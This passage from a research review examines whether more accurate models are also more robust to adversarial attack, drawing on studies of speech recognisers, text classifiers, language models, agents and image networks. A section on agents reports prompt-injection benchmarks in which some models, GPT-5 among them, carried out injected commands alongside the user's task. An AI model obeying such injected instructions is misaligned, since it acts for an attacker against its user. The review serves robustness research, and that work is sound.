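Training experiments measure what happens when someone makes a model more robust. Researchers can also collect models that other people have built, measure each one's clean performance, attack them all in the same way, and see whether the more accurate models are also more robust. This requires no training, so they can include models too large or expensive for them to retrain.

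### Opposite trends across models and within them

Comparing existing models can easily mislead. Suppose a company builds a classifier in three sizes and gives each size no adversarial training, some, or a lot. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Size | None | Some | A lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% / 30% | 78% / 35% | 76% / 40% |
| Medium | 88% / 40% | 86% / 45% | 84% / 50% |
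| Large | 96% / 50% | 94% / 55% | 92% / 60% |

At every model size, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by one point for each 2.5 points of robust accuracy it adds. But across all nine models, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy is 0.76, because larger models do better on both. A buyer who can afford a larger model therefore gets more of both.

Training data, architecture and careful engineering could produce the same pattern as size, so a positive correlation between accuracy and robustness doesn't show that robust training doesn't lower accuracy. A negative correlation wouldn't show that robustness lowers accuracy either, since the accurate models might be fragile for an unrelated reason. A comparison of existing models can still refute the claim that more accurate models are always easier to attack.

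Most public models have had no adversarial training. Surveying them is like looking only at the first column of the table, where accuracy and robustness always rise together and the trade-off within each row isn't visible.

### Speech recognisers

*There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), a study of attacks on Whisper, noted that researchers had not yet examined how resistance to adversarial noise relates to resistance to ordinary noise in speech recognition. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Speech Robust Bench*. They report results for 26 English and seven Spanish recognisers, but attack results for only some of them. Their 114 test conditions include background noise, echo, altered pitch and two kinds of adversarial noise. One kind is computed separately for each recording, using PGD. The other is a single pattern, computed on held-out speech and added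 to every test recording. The signal-to-noise limits run from 40 decibels down to 10, where the speech has only ten times the power of the noise.

Shah and colleagues found that more accurate speech recognisers tended to withstand ordinary disturbances better. They also tended to withstand adversarial noise better, but this link was much weaker. The study measured robustness as the rise in word error rate above the rate on clean speech. For ordinary disturbances, it divided this rise by an estimate of the loss in sound quality.

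The table shows some of their results on English audiobooks. The last two columns use different scales because only the background-noise figures include the adjustment for sound quality.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean error | Rise in background noise, adjusted | Rise under PGD, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1,000 | 1.7% | 3.0 | 61.7 |
| wav2vec2-large, self-trained | 317 | 1.8% | 9.2 | 58.0 |
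| wav2vec2-large | 317 | 3.0% | 14.4 | 44.3 |
| Whisper-large | 1,550 | 3.9% | 2.0 | 43.6 |
| Whisper-medium | 769 | 3.9% | 2.4 | 51.9 |
| Whisper-small | 244 | 4.3% | 4.0 | 71.1 |
| Whisper-base | 74 | 5.9% | 6.6 | 96.7 |
| MMS | 965 | 15.4% | 5.5 | 44.6 |

Among the Whisper models, larger ones were generally more accurate and withstood both kinds of noise better. But of the two wav2vec2-large models, which are the same size, the one with the lower clean error was more vulnerable to adversarial noise. This self-trained model was trained on far more speech, and its total error under PGD was 59.8%, compared with 47.3% for the other. On recorded talks, it also had less clean error (13.5% against 16.5%) but more under attack (37.5% against 34.4%). This resembles the invented example, except that the two models differed in their data and not in adversarial training, so the pair doesn't show how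 robust training would affect accuracy.

Measuring the rise in error, instead of the total, makes accurate models look more fragile. MMS and the self-trained wav2vec2 both reached about 60% error under PGD, but the rise was 13 points smaller for MMS because its error was higher before the attack. The English averages also cover different recordings for different models. Canary's PGD figure comes only from audiobooks, while those for wav2vec2 and Whisper also include talks, on which wav2vec2 was much harder to attack. The average PGD rise is 61.7 points for Canary and 31.1 for wav2vec2-large, but the gap is about half as large on audiobooks alone.

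The ranking also depends on the attack. Averaged over audiobooks and talks, PGD raised error by 88.5 points for Whisper-base and 31.1 for wav2vec2-large. The single noise pattern reversed the order, raising error by 2.7 points for Whisper-base and 16.6 for wav2vec2-large.

Olivier and Raj (2022) had already found such reversals when they compared older and newer recognisers in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. They attacked seven models, all trained on the same collection of audiobooks. The targeted attack in the table, Carlini–Wagner, searches for the quietest noise that produces the attacker's chosen sentence. The genetic attack is untargeted, with noise at about 20 decibels.

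| Model | Clean error | Targeted attack success | Signal-to-noise ratio of targeted attack | Error under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, seq2seq | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer, seq2seq | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec2-base, 100 hours | 6.3% | 100% | 35 dB | 13.2% |
| wav2vec2-base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% |
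| wav2vec2-large | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

The newer models are easier to fool with the targeted attack. It always succeeded against wav2vec2-large, the most accurate of the seven models, with about a sixtieth of the relative noise power it used against the LSTM seq2seq model, where it often failed. But wav2vec2-large was the most robust to the genetic attack, and the transformers were also harder to attack with PGD than the LSTMs. The targeted and genetic results come from only 100 recordings, but the differences are large. The targeted results also cast doubt on wav2vec2's good results in *Speech Robust Bench*, since resisting PGD evidently doesn't mean resisting a stronger attack.

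Newer recognisers are also vulnerable to transfer attacks from a shared public model, like those Nafez and colleagues later used. Olivier and Raj computed noise on the pretrained wav2vec2-base network before it was fine-tuned for transcription. At 30 decibels, this noise raised the 960-hour model's error from 3.5% to 48.8%. With the same noise, the larger wav2vec2, which started from different weights, had an error of only 3.4%. High accuracy therefore did not make a model vulnerable to this attack.

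### Text models trained on different data

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (*Generalized but not Robust?*, 2022) compared models that differ mainly in their training data. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI and BERT on Natural Questions, questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. For each task, they compared standard training with four methods meant to help on unfamiliar kinds of text: adding other datasets, adding edited copies of the training examples, discouraging the model from using known shortcuts (debiasing), and discarding the easiest 90% of examples (filtering).

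The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ordinary test examples, on text from other sources, and on test examples altered by six preset kinds of edit, such as swapping letters or replacing words with synonyms.

| Training | SNLI: clean | Other sources | Edited | Questions: clean | Other sources | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 |
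| More datasets | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| Edited copies | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 64.6 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 |

On SNLI, the three methods other than filtering slightly raised accuracy on edited text but lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 8 points. In question answering, the same three methods improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Attacks that searched for each model's mistakes also indicated improved robustness, since they needed slightly more attempts against models using these methods than against standard ones.

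The apparent trade-off on SNLI is weak evidence that robustness costs accuracy. The gains on edited text are at most 0.4 points. The debiased model also scored 89.2% after one type of edit, compared with 81.8% on unedited text. This gap would be strange if both scores came from the same examples, so the clean and edited scores may not be directly comparable.

A model can do well on unfamiliar text without resisting attacks. On SNLI, filtering the training data gave the best accuracy on text from other sources and the worst on edited text. Filtering also left the model with a tenth of the data, which probably explains part of the low accuracy on edited text. When Gokhale and colleagues varied the number of training images in a test with handwritten digits, accuracy on unfamiliar digits and robustness to attacks rose together. The amount of data, like model size, can therefore create a positive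 correlation between the two.

### Language models of different sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) separated model size from other differences better than most surveys do. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, which have similar architectures and training data. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text. They counted only attacks on texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

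On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, which had a clean accuracy of 86.1%, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which had a clean accuracy of 95.5%. In spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the task of judging whether one word is longer than another, clean accuracy rose from 87.6% for the smallest model to 96.0% for the largest, but robustness did not improve. Among the Qwen models, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others.

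Howe and colleagues also adversarially trained models at each size, so each model can be compared before and after training, which most surveys don't allow. Five rounds of training reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. This is much better evidence than a correlation across models that robustness can improve without a loss of accuracy, but it applies only to this set of perturbations. The added tokens leave the original text intact, so a classifier may be able to ignore them without giving up any useful feature. When the attacker put the tokens at the beginning of the text instead, the training gave no reliable protection.

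Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to become robust. At any fixed size, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so if the trend continues, very large models might take less computation to defend than to attack.

Newer studies also find no dependable benefit from size or capability. Tamber and colleagues tested reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Inserted sentences fooled the larger models more often, while the 3-billion model was generally the most robust across attacks. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that, among models fine-tuned with a defence called JATMO, those that wrote better were more susceptible. *BASIS* (2026) compared six models and found that the effect of size depended on how strongly the prompt warned against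 injected instructions. When the warning was weak, larger models could still follow the attacker's instructions.

The largest tests of agents had similar results. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against models that scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but with so few models the correlation of −0.31 could easily be chance (p = 0.3). The trend was clearer within the Claude family, where attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a capable model, had the highest rate, 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its capability does.

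Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, measured benign utility as well as attack success. Their agents carried out 40 tasks by typing commands into a computer, with malicious instructions injected into files, web content and program output. A judge model decided whether each task or attack succeeded. These are some of the results for 19 models.

| Model | Benign utility | Attack success |
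|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% |

Three models each completed 92.5% of ordinary tasks, but attacks succeeded more than three times as often against one of them as against another. Across the 18 models with a score on ordinary tasks, the correlation between that score and attack success works out to only about 0.07. Capability can also help the attacker. GPT-5 often treated injected commands as part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

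*INFUSE* also found different trends across and within models. Agents that took more steps when nobody attacked them tended to be easier to hijack, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within individual agents, the correlation between task length and attack success was about zero. Nguyen and colleagues therefore don't claim that longer tasks make an agent vulnerable.

The software around a model also affects how often attacks succeed. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models running in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools, only 102 succeeded. A ranking of models from one set-up may therefore not hold in another.

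### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning studies by Zhang, Li and their colleagues compare training methods on a few tasks rather than surveying many independently built agents. A survey like those for speech would need many agents that perform the same task, because returns from different tasks are on different scales. Howe and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which simple attacks defeated even a superhuman system. Very high natural return therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, but one system can't show whether the two tend to rise together.

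Part of the answer could come from the groups of agents that Zhang, Li and their colleagues have already trained with each method. Plotting every agent's natural return against its return under attack, instead of reporting only the median agent, would show whether the better performers in a group are also more robust. Since the agents in each group share a task and a training method, differences in size or data could not produce any correlation between the two returns.

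## Experiments that vary one suspected cause

Existing models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show why robust training lowers clean performance. A better test is to change one suspected cause, such as the amount of data, and measure whether the drop in clean performance grows or shrinks. Most of the experiments below use images, so applying their results to language, speech and reinforcement learning is partly guesswork.

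### Labelled data

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many. They used subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as dogs and fish. They suggest that the altered images act as extra training examples, which help most when real ones are scarce. The benefit was weaker for photographs than for MNIST digits, possibly because ignoring small pixel changes helps less with recognising photographs.

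Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10. They trained on all 50,000 images and on subsets as small as 1,250, and adversarial training lowered clean accuracy most on the smallest subsets. On the full set, clean accuracy was 94.63% with ordinary training and 92.69% with adversarial training at a budget of 2/255.

Tsipras and colleagues trained robust networks only on attacked images, by default at 4/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. Raghunathan and colleagues instead gave clean and attacked images equal weight, and trained until the networks classified almost all of both correctly. If the accuracy loss first grows with more data and then shrinks, as in the theory of Min and colleagues, the two groups may have measured different parts of the same curve. Repeating both experiments with the same network and budget would test this. For now, the shrinking loss supports a shortage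 of data as the cause, while the growing loss fits conflicting features better.

The text and speech results described earlier don't isolate the effect of dataset size, because SMART's small and large datasets were for different tasks and TransferBreaker's were in different languages. A direct test in text would train the same model on progressively smaller subsets of MNLI, from all 393,000 examples down to 2,500, with and without perturbations at each size. A similar test for speech would vary the hours of audio in one language, and one for agents would vary the number of steps of experience.

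### Unlabelled and generated data

In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels the extra images, so researchers can add data without human labelling. The robust network trains on the original and new images, both clean and attacked. With n labelled images x and m new images x̃, the loss is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}\tfrac12\big[\ell(x_i,y_i)+\ell(x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j}\tfrac12\big[\ell(\tilde x_j,\hat y_j)+\ell(\tilde x_j^{\text{adv}},\hat y_j)\big]$$

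Here ŷ is the label the ordinary network assigned. Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10 and set λ to 0.9, so the new images accounted for most of the loss. The table gives results at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
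| Adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The fairest comparison trains the ordinary network on the extra images too. The gap in clean accuracy then falls from 7.9 points to 4.6 for adversarial training, and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. The extra images removed about 40% of the loss in both cases and also improved robustness, which is strong evidence that a shortage of data causes part of the loss.

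Better training settings may explain some of the improvement. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that, with all other settings unchanged, self-training raised an ordinary network's accuracy by only 0.4 points, to the same 96.4%. That implies a starting accuracy of 96.0%, not 95.2%. The paper also notes that aggressive data augmentation brings the same model to 97.4%, which would widen the remaining gap.

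At smaller budgets the loss seems to disappear. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network with a budget of 2/255. Robust self-training raised its clean accuracy from 92.69% to 95.15%, and its accuracy under PGD from 77.87% to 83.50%. The ordinary network had 94.63% clean accuracy but was trained without the extra images. If those images had raised its accuracy by the same 0.4 points, it would have reached about 95.0%, close to the robust network's accuracy.

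A simulation in an earlier paper by the same group, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), suggests how this works. The true function is a staircase, and a curve has to fit a few points on it. Ordinary training fits a nearly straight line that is never far from the steps. Robust training also makes the curve follow the flat step around each point, which can bend it far from the staircase elsewhere. Robust self-training uses the line from ordinary training to label many more points, which keeps the robust curve near the staircase and removes most of the loss of accuracy.

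The labels are important. Raghunathan and colleagues also list a method that uses the same extra images without labelling them, and only penalises changes in the network's predictions. Its clean accuracy was 83.2%, slightly below that of TRADES without any extra images. This complicates Liu and colleagues' suggestion that unlabelled text may be what lets ALUM improve both accuracy and robustness. ALUM uses a similar penalty, but its pretraining also has a right answer for every example, because the model must predict hidden words.

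Generated images could supply far more data than collections of photographs. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was trained with them, but researchers can't isolate their effect by comparing it with the smaller standard model listed there. They would need to train one architecture with both ordinary and robust training, each with and without the generated images. The same design would work for text from a language model, synthetic speech or simulated experience.

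### Natural and unnatural perturbations

Stutz and colleagues report that training on natural-looking perturbations improved clean accuracy. They used images of letters, handwritten characters, clothing and faces, varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, and averaged the results of five networks at each size. They used a separate image generator for each class, so that altering an image of one letter would not turn it into another. They also found that adding data made a given network more accurate without making it easier to attack.

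This supports the idea that natural perturbations help, but not that unnatural ones cause accuracy to fall. The method also depends on the generator. Even with class-specific generators, some altered letters were malformed and so not strictly on the manifold.

Raghunathan and colleagues compared natural and unnatural perturbations more closely, because they used the same type of network on CIFAR-10 for both. They trained one set of networks on small pixel changes and another on pictures rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of their width or height. In the "worst of 10" method, they tried ten random rotations and shifts of each picture and trained the network on the one it handled worst. The last column uses the same type of perturbation as in training.

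| Perturbation in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | About 0% |
| Pixel changes up to 1/255 | 94.15% | 85.59% |
| Pixel changes up to 2/255 | 92.69% | 77.87% |
| Random rotation and shift | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Worst of 10 rotations and shifts | 95.0% | 73.9% |

Training on rotations and shifts made the network far more robust to them and slightly raised clean accuracy, while training on pixel changes lowered clean accuracy. This fits the off-manifold explanation, since a tilted photograph still looks like a photograph. It also fits the conflicting-features explanation. Rotation leaves fine textures largely intact, but pixel changes can hide or reverse them, so a network that resists pixel changes may have to stop using useful texture cues.

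Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, tried to make images more like text. They argue that an altered text can be something a person might write, such as a sentence with a typo, while most attacked images would never occur. Their method converts an image into a grid of "visual words" from a fixed codebook, then converts it back. During training, it finds pixel changes that would raise the loss on the reconstructed image, adds them to the original and converts the result in the same way, which changes some of the visual words.

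On ImageNet, this raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from 76.13% to 76.52%, and its accuracy under a one-step gradient attack from 12.19% to 30.66%. Mao and colleagues also varied the converter. In the table, a lower FID means that the reconstructed images resemble real ones more closely.

| Converter | FID | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack |
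|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN, 16,384 visual words | 1.14 | 76.52% | 30.66% |
| VQGAN, 256 visual words | 1.49 | 76.52% | 30.46% |
| VQGAN, coarser grid, trained on ImageNet | 4.98 | 75.88% | 30.28% |
| VQGAN, coarser grid, trained on OpenImages | 5.15 | 75.65% | 30.48% |
| DALL-E | 32.01 | 75.23% | 30.17% |

Clean accuracy fell as the images became less realistic, although robustness hardly changed. With the three worst converters, clean accuracy was lower than with ordinary training. This supports the off-manifold explanation, because accuracy varied with how natural the training images looked even when robustness was similar. However, poor converters also discard detail, which could lower accuracy even without an attack.

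A control experiment by Mao and colleagues makes the comparison with text less convincing. Clean accuracy was already high when they converted the images to visual words without attacking them, so much of the gain in clean accuracy may have come from the conversion itself. Visual words also didn't remove the trade-off, since strengthening the attack improved robustness but eventually lowered clean accuracy.

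### Whether word vectors stay close to natural text

Liu and colleagues conjecture that perturbing word vectors keeps training closer to the data manifold than perturbing pixels does, but they don't test this. Their experiments can't settle it, because ALUM changes each number in a word vector by at most 0.00001 during pretraining. A vector moved that little is still almost identical to a real word's vector, whichever direction it moves in.

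The conjecture looks less plausible with larger changes. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) points out that perturbed vectors typically don't correspond to any word. If perturbations help because they are natural, moving a vector only towards the vectors of real words should work better than moving it in any direction.

*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) comes close to testing this by restricting perturbations to such directions. In the earlier two-number classifier example, moving "good" from (3, 1) towards "fine" at (2, 0) lowers praise and criticism equally, so the score stays the same. An unrestricted attack lowers praise while raising criticism, which neither synonym in that example does. With the restriction, the model doesn't have to resist such changes.

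The restricted method matched or beat unrestricted training on sentiment, topic classification and the detection of grammatical errors. This supports the conjecture only mildly, because if natural directions helped a lot, the improvement should have been clear. The restricted vectors usually stop between two words, so they aren't natural inputs either.

*MPAT* (2024) suggests another test. It trains on paraphrases and synonym replacements and perturbs word vectors. It also adds a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps the network's internal representation of the altered text close to that of the original. Training the same model with λ at zero and at several higher values would show whether staying closer to the original representation preserves accuracy.

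In speech and control, researchers have made attacks narrower or weaker, but the noise and false observations they use are still artificial. Speech recognisers lost less accuracy when they trained only on noise computed against the public model, and agents kept more of their return without an attack when they trained against reward-preserving attacks. A direct test in speech would compare artificial noise with accents or room echo, each set to raise an ordinary recogniser's error by the same amount.

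### Perturbation size

Tsipras and colleagues varied the budget while keeping the rest of the training the same. The table shows clean accuracy for two datasets and two ways of measuring the budget.

| Dataset and budgets | Ordinary | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.36% | 98.99% | 97.37% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 99.31% | 99.41% | 99.24% | 97.79% |
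| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 20/255, 80/255, 320/255 | 92.20% | 91.77% | 88.38% | 75.75% |

On MNIST, clean accuracy rose at the smallest budget and fell at the middle one. But the gains were only five or ten digits in a test set of 10,000, so they could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, even the smallest budget slightly lowered clean accuracy.

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy very little when the attacks made only very small changes. At the smallest ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points and raised accuracy under attack from 45.60% to 84.70%. At the largest budget, it lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points and raised accuracy under attack from 3.30% to 39.76%. Training on a mix of clean and attacked images at the largest budget recovered 6.0 points of clean accuracy but lost 5.3 points of accuracy under attack.

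These results may explain why small word-vector perturbations seem harmless, but they don't identify the cause of the accuracy loss. Four of the proposed causes would make the loss grow gradually with the perturbation budget, because a larger budget lets an attacker reverse more features, requires more data, moves inputs further from the data manifold and makes optimisation harder.

In text, researchers have mostly looked for the perturbation size that gives the best clean performance. A more informative test would keep increasing the size until perturbations are large enough to turn a word into a synonym, which in the earlier FreeLB example means about 13 times the usual size. If clean accuracy then fell as it did on CIFAR-10, perturbation size would partly explain the apparent difference between text and images.

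### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues also produced a trade-off without adversarial training. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. A classifier that used only a few strongly correlated pixels was more robust than an adversarially trained one.

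This is the most direct support for the explanation based on conflicting features. Training used no altered images, so unnatural inputs, wrong labels and the difficulty of training against an attacker can't explain the result. But the experiment used only a linear classifier and two digits, and a deep network may be able to extract robust information from pixels that are fragile on their own.

A similar experiment in text could use the same vector for all the words in a group of close synonyms, then train normally. Swapping words within a group would then have no effect. If clean accuracy still fell, the classifier must have lost useful information in the choice of words. The groups would have to be small and carefully checked, since chains of synonyms can link "good" to "bad". A speech experiment could remove sound details fainter than the noise an attacker is allowed to add, and a control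 experiment could round each sensor reading to steps larger than the change an attacker is allowed to make. Rounding doesn't fully block an attack, because a small change can still push a reading across a rounding boundary, but it would show how much return depends on the lost detail.

### Perturbations that change the answer

For images, changed answers are unlikely to explain the early part of the accuracy loss, though the evidence is indirect. Tsipras and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks can make an image look like a different class, but they used a budget of about 32/255 to show this for CIFAR-10. Training at 2/255, a sixteenth of that budget, already lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Some ambiguous images may still change class at smaller budgets.

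The closest test in text is Yoo and Qi's comparison of synonyms with substitutes from a masked language model, but the two kinds of substitution differed in attack strength as well as in how often they preserved the correct label. Researchers could separate these causes by training one classifier on all the masked model's substitutions and another on only those that human readers judge to preserve the label, after matching the number of examples and the attack's success rate. If only the first classifier lost clean accuracy, wrong labels would explain the loss.

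Speech researchers could similarly discard attacked recordings that listeners transcribe differently from the originals. In a small grid world, where researchers can calculate the best action in every state, they could exclude every false observation that makes a different action look best. Any remaining loss of natural return would have to come from something other than those observations.

### Capacity, training time and normalisation

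Network capacity can limit robust training, but it doesn't explain every loss of accuracy. The smaller network of Raghunathan and colleagues could fit attacked training images only when the attack budget was small, so a larger network might have done better at 8/255. At 2/255, however, the small network fitted almost all its training images, clean and attacked, and still lost 1.9 points of accuracy on clean test images. Adding data more than recovered that loss without a larger network, which suggests the network lacked data rather than capacity.

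When Mao and colleagues raised the attack on visual words to its strongest setting, a ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell, while a vision transformer's barely changed. They suspect that the transformer can represent more complex patterns. The two networks also differ in architecture and training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity.

Longer training can also explain part of a difference in scores. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, longer pretraining raised BERT's F1 score from 76.5 to 77.8, while ALUM scored 80.2. Longer training therefore explains about a third of ALUM's gain, much as it did on MNLI. In speech, doubling the number of passes through the training data recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

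Another suspected cause is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread across many images. Suppose a value averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, each with a variance of 1. An equal mixture of the two has an average of 1 and a variance of 2, so the network converts a typical clean value of 0 into (0 − 1)/√2 = −0.71. Normalising clean images separately would leave it at 0.

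AdvProp, a method by Xie and colleagues, uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images and shares the rest of the network. According to *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), AdvProp improved clean accuracy on ImageNet. The paper also describes later work in which removing batch normalisation kept clean accuracy high during adversarial training but weakened robustness to stronger attacks. Normalisation thus accounts for some of the accuracy loss on images, but changing it can also reduce the gain in robustness.

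The benefit doesn't extend to every network. Mao and colleagues tested AdvProp and other methods on a vision transformer, which normalises each image separately and so never mixes the statistics of clean and attacked images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.91% | 44.32% |
| AdvProp | 79.54% | 72.38% |
| Fast AdvProp | 79.02% | 70.52% |
| Pyramid adversarial training | 81.68% | 50.36% |
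| Visual words | 81.46% | 51.82% |

AdvProp slightly lowered clean accuracy here but greatly improved resistance to the one-step attack. The two methods that raised clean accuracy improved resistance much less. A version of AdvProp raised ordinary performance on two of four small object detectors and lowered it on the other two, always by less than half a point.

BERT also normalises each text on its own, so mixed statistics can't explain why it lost accuracy when trained on word substitutions. They could still matter in speech recognisers or agents that use batch normalisation. An experiment could test this by replacing only the normalisation layers in one of those models and repeating the same adversarial training.

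### A matched experiment across fields

None of these experiments varies the same factor in the same way across images, text, speech and control. An experiment that did would use a similar transformer in each field, with the same relative amount of pretraining. Researchers would set three perturbation budgets by a common standard, such as the points at which people still give the original answer for 99%, 95% and 90% of altered inputs. For a driving agent, people could judge whether the right action had changed.

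At each budget, researchers would train models on 1%, 10% and 100% of the data, with and without extra unlabelled data, and repeat every run several times. They would test robustness with strong adaptive attacks and report the loss of clean performance as a share of the ordinary model's error or, for agents, of its return. If the loss disappeared with more data in every field, that would point to a shortage of data. If it persisted in images but not in text, at equal budgets and equal robustness, that would suggest that the difference comes from the inputs themselves.

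The control experiment would also need to train the same network on the same driving task against the same camera attack, once by copying recorded human actions and once by trial and error. If only the network that copied humans lost performance, the way agents learn would explain the difference between the robot results and those from Atari and MuJoCo.
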